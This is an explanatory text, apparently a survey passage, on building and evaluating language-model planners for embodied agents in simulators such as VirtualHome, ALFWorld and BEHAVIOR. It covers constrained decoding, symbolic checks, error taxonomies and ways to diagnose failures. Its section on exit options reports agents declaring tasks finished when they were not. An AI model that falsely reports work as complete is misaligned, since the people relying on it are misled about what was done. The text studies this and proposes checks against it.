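- To throw away an apple, the agent usually picked it up, opened the bin and chose "drop". In this simulator, dropping an object only takes it out of the agent's hand, and success requires "put in". The agent succeeded 2% of the time, with or without a guide. When Borro and colleagues removed "drop" from the menu, it succeeded 68% of the time without a guide and every time with one.
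- To brush its teeth, the agent usually picked up both the toothbrush and the toothpaste, which left no free hand to open the tube. "Open toothpaste" then vanished from the menu, and the agent often failed to work out that it should put something down. With a tube that was already open, success without a guide went from 12% to 100%.

The menu did make the agent much better at coping with surprises. Borro and colleagues changed the starting state of four tasks, for example by leaving the fridge, microwave and bin open. The success rate of rough plans written without knowledge of the home dropped from 48% to zero, since a plan that begins by opening an open fridge fails immediately. With the menu, success fell only from 69% to 66%.

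### Blocking tokens as the model writes

Constrained decoding restricts the model's output to actions on the list. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Before each choice, a program sets the probability to zero for any token that would not continue a listed action.

Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, define the rule. Let s be the current state and u the part of the action written so far. Then

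Allowed(s, u) = all tokens v for which u followed by v begins the name of an action whose preconditions hold in s

The program divides the probabilities of the remaining tokens by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. After each complete action, it updates its record of the state with the action's effects and works out which actions are now allowed. An action can therefore make "grab milk" available at the next step.

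In this constructed example, an agent with empty hands is next to a closed fridge. Its executable actions are "open fridge", "walk table" and "walk sink". For simplicity, each word is one token, and the probabilities are invented.

| Next word | Model's probability | Allowed? | After blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| grab | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| open | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 / 0.36 = 0.83 |
| walk | 0.06 | Yes | 0.06 / 0.36 = 0.17 |
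| anything else | 0.04 | No | 0 |

The model was about to write "grab milk", but "grab" is unavailable until the record shows that the fridge is open. It writes "open" instead, and then the only word it can choose is "fridge".

If a sponge is within the agent's reach, "grab sponge" is executable, so the program has to allow "grab". The model writes "grab" as the start of "grab milk", but "milk" is then blocked and "sponge" is the only word left. The agent picks up the sponge even if the model gave "sponge" only a 1% chance after "grab". In that case the whole action had a probability of 0.006, far below that of "open fridge". Scoring complete actions, as SayCan does, would have avoided this, as would a search that can backtrack from a bad start.

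### Constraints and search together

Albinhassan and colleagues combine constrained decoding with such a search in a two-phase agent. In the first phase, a vision-language model explores the home by going to places, opening containers and looking around. A program adds a fact such as "the apple is in the fridge" to the state record only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction support it.

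In the second phase the model no longer sees images and writes a plan under the token rule, with the actions' preconditions and effects in PDDL. Monte Carlo tree search explores many continuations and returns to the promising ones. A plan that reaches the goal gets a fixed reward. Any other plan gets −h − λ × length, where h is a standard planning program's estimate of the distance still to go and λ is a small penalty. The agent then carries out the best plan without looking again.

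The tests covered 200 VirtualHome tasks and 134 ALFWorld tasks, with open Qwen3.5 models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The 9B model did best, completing 99.5% of the VirtualHome tasks and 97.8% of the ALFWorld tasks. The table gives success rates for the other two models. In every row except the first, the runs start from the state record that the same model built while exploring.

| How the agent plans | VirtualHome, 4B | VirtualHome, 27B | ALFWorld, 4B | ALFWorld, 27B |
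|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action at a time from camera images | 5.5% | 62.5% | 1.5% | 26.9% |
| Plain writing | 66.0% | 61.0% | 2.4% | 15.4% |
| Extended thinking | 47.0% | 59.0% | 5.6% | 16.9% |
| Constraints only | 84.0% | 98.5% | 24.0% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 78.0% | 99.0% | 4.8% | 29.2% |
| Constraints and search | 94.5% | 99.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |

In VirtualHome, constraints alone were nearly enough for the 27B model. In ALFWorld, constraints and search each solved less than a third of the tasks on their own, but together they solved over 95%. Albinhassan and colleagues attribute this difference to plan length, which reached 30 actions in ALFWorld and at most eight in VirtualHome. With constraints only, every action is executable, but the model follows plausible plans that don't reach the goal. With search only, much of the computation goes into plans that can't be executed.

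The combination also generated up to four times fewer tokens than having the model think for longer, and 1.5 times fewer than search without constraints. It needed about four to six images per task, while agents that chose each action from camera images used 13 to 34. The token counts exclude the search program's computing time, which could reach 250 seconds per task.

Most of the remaining failures happened before planning began. Averaged over the three models, exploration produced a wrong or incomplete state in 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks. Typical causes were small objects, such as a fork that blended into the tabletop, and long searches that never opened the right container. In another 1% of ALFWorld tasks, the state was usable but no plan succeeded, and all of these failures occurred with the 4B model.

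The agent received each goal as a logical formula, which a fixed program derived from the benchmark's annotations, so the search could recognise success exactly. A planner reading an instruction wouldn't have that formula. Given a correct state, correct rules and an exact goal, an ordinary planning program might well solve most of these tasks with no language model in the second phase, but the ablations don't include that comparison.

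The benefit may also be smaller for the strongest models. When choosing actions directly from images, Gemini 3 Flash reached 91.0% in VirtualHome but only 50.8% in ALFWorld.

### Symbolic checks around a planner

Many hosted models don't let a program block individual tokens. Byrd, Rivera and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Natural Language Action Planning for Resilient Embodied Systems*, leave the model's writing alone and put a symbolic planner, a program that searches for plans in PDDL, on either side of it. Their system, SCLPlan, repeats four steps:

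1. A language model translates the task into a PDDL goal.
2. The symbolic planner looks for a complete plan. If it finds one, the agent carries it out, and the task ends if every action succeeds.
3. If there is no plan, or an action fails, the language model proposes one next action in the style of ReAct.
4. The symbolic planner looks for a way to reach a state in which that action's preconditions hold. If they hold already, the agent acts. Otherwise it carries out the missing steps first.

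The fourth step does more than a yes-or-no check. If the model proposes "grab milk" in front of a closed fridge, the planner inserts "open fridge". These are the success rates:

| Test | ReAct alone | ReAct with step 4 | Full SCLPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 35.1% | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| ALFWorld, 134 tasks, GPT-4o | 61.9% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| 16 harder simulated tasks, GPT-4o-mini | 6.2% | 68.8% | 62.5% |
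| 16 harder simulated tasks, GPT-4o | 31.2% | 75.0% | 93.8% |
| Spot robot, 10 tasks, GPT-4o | 50% | 70% | 100% |

The symbolic planner alone completed three of the ten tasks on Spot. In one of the tasks it failed, a person would hand over a bag only in exchange for a drink, and the PDDL rules did not include this condition.

In ALFWorld, the symbolic planner found a complete plan in 94% to 97% of tasks, so the language model mainly translated the goal. This makes it more likely that an ordinary planner could also have handled the second phase of Albinhassan and colleagues' agent. But their agent had to work out the state from images, while the simulator gave SCLPlan the true state. On the harder tasks, which had no ready-made actions for heating or cleaning, the symbolic planner almost never found a complete plan. The language model chose about 64% of the actions in those tasks, and step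 4 supplied most of the rest.

There are too few robot results to rank the versions reliably. ReAct by itself completed all three tasks that ReAct with step 4 failed, which looks like variation between runs.

Adding the symbolic parts can leave a developer worse off in at least one case, although Byrd and colleagues argue that the developer loses nothing. If the language model translates the goal wrongly, the symbolic planner can find a flawless plan for the wrong goal, and SCLPlan will mark the task complete. Step 4 has a similar weakness, since it prepares for whatever action the model outputs, including a foolish one.

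### When no option is good

All these methods keep invented actions from reaching the environment, and the stricter ones also block listed actions that can't work yet. The chosen action can still be a bad one. If the useful action isn't on the list, a model that has to choose from the list will pick something else, and the environment will execute it without an error. Some valid actions even spoil the goal without causing an error, such as cutting lettuce on an unwashed board.

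An obvious remedy is to let the model decline. "Do nothing" and "none of these" sound alike but have different consequences.

"Do nothing" is an action, one of the 17 in Crafter, and time passes while the agent waits. Waiting is right when a microwave is in use and wrong when a zombie is three steps away, so "do nothing" is a safe fallback only in environments that change only when the agent acts.

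If the model answers "None of these," a program should catch the answer before it reaches the environment, then gather another observation, set a new sub-goal, show the model more of the action list or ask a person. Huang and colleagues' cutoff score is a crude version of this check, because it leaves a step unmapped if nothing on the list resembles it. But the plan then ends, which is one reason their plans lost correctness. Replanning from that point would probably have reduced that loss.

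Exit options such as "done" and "none of these" can also let a model stop too soon. SayCan scores "done" as one of its options, and most of its failures on long tasks came from choosing it early, for example after bringing one object out of two. Among the agents that Albinhassan and colleagues ran directly from images, the 27B Qwen model ended 13.4% of all ALFWorld tasks by declaring them finished when they weren't, and the 9B model did so in 18.7%. A program can guard against this by checking that the goal or sub-goal has been met before it accepts "done", and by limiting how many times in a row the model may answer "none of these".

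With constrained decoding, the model can write the exit only if the program adds it to the allowed answers. Even then, the exit is available only at the first token, so a model that has already written "grab" can't switch to the exit when "milk" turns out to be blocked. This is less of a problem with numbered menus, because the prompt lists every complete option before the model picks a number.

It also helps to let the model reason freely and constrain only its final answer. Ahn and colleagues had PaLM write a short explanation before SayCan scored the skills. This let the system handle requests such as one for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, where scoring alone tends to miss the "without".

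No published work seems to compare the same action list with and without a "none of these" option. Borro and colleagues' toothpaste task would be a good test, because the agent holds two objects, the action it needs is no longer listed, and every remaining option is valid.

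## Measuring the planner and finding which step failed

In 2024, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write a complete list of actions for each of 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, and 47 of the plans reached the goal. That score doesn't reveal whether the other 53 contained invented actions, skipped a closed door or ran perfectly towards the wrong result, and each fault needs a different remedy. Li and colleagues therefore classified the failures:

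- 36 plans left out a step that a later action needed.
- 9 had steps in the wrong order.
- 6 ran to the end and missed the goal.
- 1 used an object in a way that the object doesn't allow.
- 1 named something that the environment doesn't have.

A developer who saw only "47%" might have blocked invented names, which could have fixed one failed task, while better precondition checks could have fixed up to 45.

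### Four abilities, tested separately

The Embodied Agent Interface, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, tests a model on one job at a time and supplies correct inputs for each. A model that misreads goals can therefore still get a perfect score for sequencing actions.

| Ability | What the model gets | What it writes | How a program scores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation | Instruction in English, starting state | The goal as logical conditions | Overlap with reference conditions |
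| Sub-goal decomposition | Starting state, correct formal goal | A sequence of states to bring about | A search finds actions that link the states, and a simulator runs them |
| Action sequencing | Starting state, correct formal goal | A list of actions | A simulator runs them |
| Transition modelling | Names of actions and their objects, the task | Each action's preconditions and effects in PDDL | Overlap with human-written rules, and whether a planning program can find a plan with them |

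The overlap score, F1, combines precision P (the share of the model's conditions that are in the reference) with recall R (the share of the reference conditions that the model found) as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). In an example from *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026), the reference for "wash dishes with dishwasher" has five conditions: the dishwasher is closed, it is on, and it holds the plate, the cup and the dish soap. A model that omits only the soap has a precision of 4/4 and a recall of 4/5, so its F1 is 0.89.

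On goal interpretation, GPT-4o scored 79.2% in BEHAVIOR but 36.5% in VirtualHome, where its precision was 26.4%. Many of the extra conditions it listed were intermediate steps, such as an open freezer for the task "drink". Models also left out relations that people rarely mention. For "serve a meal", every model put the chicken on the table, but the reference has the chicken on a plate and the plate on the table.

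The two scores for transition modelling can disagree. In VirtualHome, Gemini 1.5 Pro's rules had an F1 of only 34.1%, yet the planning program found a plan with them in 91.9% of tasks. An example from GPT-4o shows how two wrong rules can still produce a plan. The correct rule for "plug in" also covers VirtualHome devices that have a switch but no plug, while GPT-4o's rule covers only devices with a plug. But GPT-4o's rule for "switch on" also omitted the requirement that the device be plugged in, so the planner could switch on the devices without plugs anyway. When Li and colleagues combined GPT-4o's "plug in" rule with the correct "switch on" rule, the planner found no plan.

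### One plan with every error

The following plan is an invented example. The agent stands within reach of a closed fridge and a table, with empty hands. The milk is in the fridge and an empty glass is on the table. The goal is a glass of milk and a closed fridge. A real run would stop at the first action that can't be executed, so each line in the table below is judged as if the program had skipped the faulty lines before it.

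| Line | Plan | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Summon milk | Invented action | It isn't on the action list |
| 2 | Grab milk | Missing step | The fridge has to be open and never has been |
| 3 | Open fridge | Fine | |
| 4 | Open fridge | Extra step | The fridge is already open |
| 5 | Grab milk | Fine | |
| 6 | Open table | Affordance error | Tables don't open |
| 7 | Put milk on table | Fine | |
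| 8 | Pour milk into glass | Wrong order | The agent has to hold the milk, and did until line 7 |
| 9 | Grab | Wrong number of arguments | It names no object |
| 10 | Close fri | Parsing error | The text breaks off |

The plan also misses its goal, because it leaves the fridge open and the glass empty.

For each action that the environment recognises, the program checks whether the object allows the action, then whether the action's effect already holds, then whether the preconditions hold. If a precondition fails, the program checks the earlier steps of the run. It labels the error a missing step if the precondition never held, and a wrong order if it held earlier. This distinction is a little arbitrary, since the natural repair for line 8 is to pick the milk up again, which is also a missing step, so it makes sense to read the two rates together.

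### Error rates in 2024

Li and colleagues tested 18 models. The table below gives action-sequencing results for seven of them, as percentages of plans. BEHAVIOR has 100 tasks, so one percentage point there is one task. The Embodied Agent Interface project page lists the exact model versions, including GPT-4o from May 2024 and o1-preview from September 2024.

| Model | BEHAVIOR: goal reached | BEHAVIOR: invented item | BEHAVIOR: missing step | VirtualHome: goal reached | VirtualHome: invented item | VirtualHome: missing step |
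|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 81 | 0 | 6 | 65.2 | 11.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 0 | 25 | 76.7 | 2.0 | 14.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 51 | 0 | 35 | 64.9 | 17.0 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o | 47 | 1 | 36 | 71.5 | 2.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42 | 0 | 39 | 76.7 | 1.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34 | 2 | 38 | 59.0 | 14.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10 | 15 | 44 | 21.3 | 34.1 | 30.8 |

In BEHAVIOR, the stronger models hardly ever invented anything. Their main problem was missing steps, which only o1-preview largely avoided. Li and colleagues note that their prompts did not describe the actions in detail, so the models had to guess most preconditions from common sense. Typical omissions were soaking a brush before scrubbing a stain and opening a container before taking something out. GPT-4o's "open" actions always worked, but it failed both tasks that required slicing, which the agent can do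 only if it is already holding a knife.

The ranking reverses on VirtualHome, where Mistral Large, a conventional model from early 2024, came first with 78.4% and o1-preview fell behind GPT-4o. Li and colleagues suggest that some models overthink these shorter tasks and act on irrelevant objects. Basic errors also seem to have contributed. Invented items affected 11.5% of o1-preview's plans and formatting errors another 6.6%, so checking names and format and allowing a second attempt might have recovered much of the loss. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Li and colleagues give o1-preview's VirtualHome success rate as 71.1% elsewhere in the paper.

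Extra steps were rare in action sequencing, at 0% to 6% for the models in the table, but they were the most common fault in sub-goal plans for VirtualHome. They appeared in 12% to 25% of the leading models' plans, usually because the model planned for something that was already true at the start. These errors did little harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had extra steps in 24.6% of its sub-goal plans, yet 92% of its plans ran. Adding up all the error rates would therefore give extra steps far too much weight.

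Splitting a goal into sub-goals was no easier overall than listing the actions. In BEHAVIOR, GPT-4o succeeded at 48% of tasks with sub-goals and 47% with actions, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview did much worse with sub-goals (39% against 60%, and 57% against 81%). In VirtualHome, sub-goals were easier, and GPT-4o succeeded at 88.8% of tasks with them, compared with 71.5% with actions. The scoring program may explain part of the BEHAVIOR result, because it limits how many actions it will insert between two sub-goals. A model that skips an intermediate state, such as an open container, can therefore fail even though its outline is sensible.

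Li and colleagues also had GPT-4o plan from its own reading of the goal. When it planned sub-goals in BEHAVIOR, success fell from 48% with the correct goal to 38% with its own. When it planned actions, the share of plans that ran hardly changed (53% with the correct goal, 55% with its own), so executability didn't reveal that the model had misread a goal.

Using feedback to replan after an error modestly raised GPT-4o's success in BEHAVIOR, from 47% to 59%, but also raised extra steps from 0% to 3%.

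### What has improved since

Fifty teams competed on the benchmark at NeurIPS 2025. *LLM-Based Control for Simulated Physical Reasoning* (Demirhan and Zadrozny, 2026) describes the entry that came 18th. It used the official prompts without any training, with GPT-4.1 for BEHAVIOR and GPT-4.1-mini for VirtualHome, and called the model again only if an answer was badly formatted. The competition's best scores, also given in the paper, came from Qwen3 models that another team had fine-tuned for these tasks.

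In the table, the transition-modelling figures for the GPT models are averages of the F1 and planner scores, as in the benchmark's overall formula. The sub-goal and action figures measure goal success.

| Ability | BEHAVIOR: GPT-4o, 2024 | BEHAVIOR: GPT-4.1, 2025 | BEHAVIOR: best fine-tuned, 2025 | VirtualHome: GPT-4o, 2024 | VirtualHome: GPT-4.1-mini, 2025 | VirtualHome: best fine-tuned, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
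| Goal interpretation | 79.2 | 78.7 | 99.6 | 36.5 | 22.1 | 65.4 |
| Sub-goal decomposition | 48.0 | 49.0 | 97.0 | 88.8 | 61.8 | 78.7 |
| Action sequencing | 47.0 | 75.0 | 98.0 | 71.5 | 68.9 | 82.6 |
| Transition modelling | 64.0 | 72.8 | 99.5 | 57.5 | 35.1 | 99.9 |

With prompting alone, the clear gain is in sequencing actions for BEHAVIOR. Demirhan and Zadrozny don't break down their results by error type, but GPT-4.1's plans ran in 83% of tasks, so at most 17% can have stopped at a missing step, less than half of GPT-4o's 36%.

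Other weaknesses barely changed. GPT-4.1 was no better than GPT-4o at interpreting BEHAVIOR goals or splitting them into sub-goals. About as many of its plans ran but missed the goal, 8% against GPT-4o's 6%. The VirtualHome figures can't show progress or decline, because the newer model tested there, GPT-4.1-mini, is small. The VirtualHome sub-goal scores may not be comparable across years, since the competition's best was ten points below GPT-4o's 2024 score.

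Fine-tuning almost eliminated the errors in BEHAVIOR, so missing steps are not a fixed limit of language models. However, a model trained for one simulator also learns that simulator's conventions, such as which conditions its annotators recorded, so near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how the model would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

VirtualHome goals remain difficult even with fine-tuning. Lei and Liang trained Qwen2.5-7B on 274 goal-interpretation records, then had it generate nine answers per task and trained it further to prefer the better ones. They added this second stage because a model's samples often include a more complete goal than its normal output. On 68 records from other kinds of task, relations between objects scored lowest with every method they compared, which matches the omitted plate in 2024.

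Small models can improve a good deal without further training. Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026, *Structured Self-Consistency*) sampled five answers per task in VirtualHome, discarded any with a broken format or an invented action, treated answers that differed only in form as the same, and chose the most common one.

| Ability and measure | OpenPangu-7B, one answer | OpenPangu-7B, five with a vote | Qwen2.5-7B, one answer | Qwen2.5-7B, five with a vote |
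|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal interpretation, F1 | 21.4 | 34.3 | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Sub-goals, goal success | 40.6 | 73.3 | 58.0 | 63.0 |
| Actions, goal success | 14.4 | 32.6 | 32.5 | 35.7 |
| Transition modelling, F1 | 6.2 | 42.1 | 16.2 | 44.3 |

The method helped most when a model's raw answers were badly formatted, which Xu and colleagues describe as OpenPangu's main weakness. It did much less for Qwen2.5's plans, which suggests that many of their faults are consistent reasoning errors. If a model leaves out the same step in all five samples, the voted plan will lack it too.

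Better models still miss steps in longer tasks. In SIMMER's 2026 cooking plans, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 violated preconditions stated in their prompts.

### PRISM: keeping interface errors out of the score

In a success rate, writing "mug" for "cup" looks the same as misunderstanding the task. Lim, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built a benchmark that tries to separate such slips from poor reasoning. An agent's target has to pass three tests:

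- Room: the object is in a room that the agent can reach from where it is.
- Sight: the object is on the list of things currently visible, with its own identifier.
- Permitted use: the object's type allows the action, so "open" works on doors and containers but not on lamps.

PRISM has five simulated apartments of four to eight rooms, 21 actions and 300 tasks that people have checked by carrying them out. An agent has 60 steps per task. There are three tiers:

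- Basic (120 tasks) names the objects, as in "pick up the mouse and relocate it to the dresser".
- Reasoning (90 tasks) gives only a hint of what the person wants, such as "I'm parched and need a glass of water". Each task takes place in a single room.
- Long-horizon (90 tasks) involves three to five objects, often in different rooms.

Lim and colleagues gave seven models a correct list of visible objects at each step, plus an inventory of every room. At each step, the model summarises progress and names the next room to visit, then picks an action in a second call. The first three columns of figures are success rates.

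| Model | Basic | Reasoning | Long-horizon | Steps, long-horizon | Tokens, long-horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.7% | 72.2% | 80.0% | 30.0 | 126,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 71.1% | 82.2% | 25.9 | 117,200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.8% | 65.6% | 74.4% | 29.5 | 113,100 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.7% | 68.9% | 64.4% | 37.0 | 159,100 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.5% | 68.9% | 65.6% | 35.7 | 190,300 |
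| GLM-4.6V | 79.2% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 38.5 | 194,300 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 66.7% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 51.6 | 245,200 |

The long-horizon tier separates the models best. The Reasoning tier hardly separates them, since the best and worst scores differ by six tasks out of 90. Some of the failures recorded there are also debatable. For example, Lim and colleagues count it as an error when an agent responds to "I'm tired" by going to a sofa instead of a bed.

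They attribute Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's collapse to context saturation, in which early steps fill the prompt and push out later sub-goals, and take its high token use as a sign of over-reasoning. Their set-up and results cast doubt on both explanations. The prompt contains only the last ten steps, so it doesn't keep growing. If the step and token averages cover the same episodes, the model used about 4,500 tokens per step in the Basic tier and 4,800 in the long-horizon tier, so nearly all the extra tokens came from taking more steps. The agent got stuck more often, but the cause is unclear.

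Removing parts of the agent was more informative. Lim and colleagues did this with GPT-5.2 on a subset they describe as 45 tasks, but every percentage is a multiple of two, which fits 50 tasks better. If there were 50, each task accounts for two percentage points.

| Change to the GPT-5.2 agent | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| No summary of progress | 38% |
| Raw list of past actions instead of the summary | 62% |
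| No inventory of rooms | 60% |
| No suggestion of the next room | 66% |
| No list of valid room names | 72% |
| Vision-language model reports the visible objects | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 picks the actions | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the summary and suggestion | 70% |

The agent's performance depended heavily on its record of progress, but very little on which of two strong models wrote that record. People completed 92% of the same tasks.

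Not every failure that remains after PRISM's checks is a reasoning failure, contrary to what Lim and colleagues claim. GPT-5.2 sometimes made up rooms when the prompt didn't include the list of room names, so part of the protection comes from the prompt. The checks also don't show whether the agent misunderstood the request or lost its place halfway through, so someone has to inspect the run to find out.

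### Finding the faulty step

A planner made of several model calls, such as SPRING, produces a series of answers that a developer can use to diagnose failures. The procedure below combines Li and colleagues' separate tests with the component swaps in PRISM.

1. Log everything at every step: the true state, the state description, each answer, the chosen action and the environment's response.
2. Find the first wrong answer in each failed run. Later errors may only be consequences of it.
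3. Rerun the tasks with one answer replaced by the correct one. A simulator can supply a correct state description, and a program can test preconditions. Correct sub-goals usually have to come from a person. The model must answer all the later questions again, because their prompts now contain different text.
4. Note which replacement raises success the most.
5. Replace answers in combination, and repeat the runs until the differences are larger than chance.

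Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, offer a measure that helps with the second step. They point out that two agents can have the same success rate although one recovers from early mistakes and the other doesn't. Their error propagation rate compares the chance of an error k steps after a mistake with the chance k steps after a correct action:

EPR_k = P(error at step t + k | error at t) − P(error at step t + k | no error at t)

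Suppose 25 of 50 mistakes were followed by another error three steps later, compared with 20 of 200 correct actions. Then EPR_3 is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. A high value doesn't prove that the first mistake caused the second, since both may come from a difficult stretch of the task. Zeng and colleagues also count an action as an error if it departs from a reference solution, which can penalise an equally good alternative.

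Here is a constructed example of the replacement test, with 100 tasks and a planner that describes the state, sets sub-goals and checks preconditions.

| Answers replaced with correct ones | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Sub-goals | 44 |
| State description | 46 |
| Precondition check | 65 |
| State description and precondition check | 82 |
| All three | 94 |

Correcting the precondition check alone solves 25 more tasks, so it is the obvious place to start. Correcting the state description alone solves only six more, but correcting both solves 42 more, which is 11 more than the separate gains add up to. In those 11 tasks, both answers were wrong, and correcting only one was not enough. The state description therefore plays a part in at least 17 failures. The six tasks that remain unsolved have some other cause, such as the low-level controller.

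Replacing single answers can also mislead in the opposite way. GPT-4o's rules for plugging in and switching on worked together, and correcting only one of them broke the plan. A drop in success after a correction suggests that another part of the planner had been compensating for the error.

The reverse test starts with every answer correct and puts the model's own answers back one at a time, so other errors can't hide the damage each one does. Li and colleagues did this with transition rules, swapping a single model-written action into an otherwise correct set. In VirtualHome, the planner found a solution in only 9% of the affected tasks when it used the model's version of "plug in", while most other actions caused little trouble.

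With 100 separate runs per condition, the difference between 40 and 46 solved tasks has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be noise. The rise from 40 to 65 is more than three and a half standard errors and very unlikely to be noise. To detect a true six-point gain at two standard errors, a developer would need about 540 runs per condition. Using the same tasks in both conditions reduces this number because the results can be compared task by task. Running the unchanged planner twice is also useful because it shows how many tasks change from failure to success by chance.

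Full runs can be expensive. A SPRING game cost about $160 at 2023 prices, so two conditions of 540 games each would cost more than $170,000. Saving a few hundred states from the logs and scoring single answers is much cheaper. For example, a program can load a saved Crafter state, have the model judge all 17 actions, and compare the verdicts with what happens when the program tries each action in the game. This tests the precondition check directly and gives thousands of judgments for the price of a few games. It doesn't show how much the errors matter, because a wrong verdict on an action the planner would never choose doesn't affect play. The saved states should therefore include many from just before failures, and a smaller number of full runs should confirm that a fix improves play.
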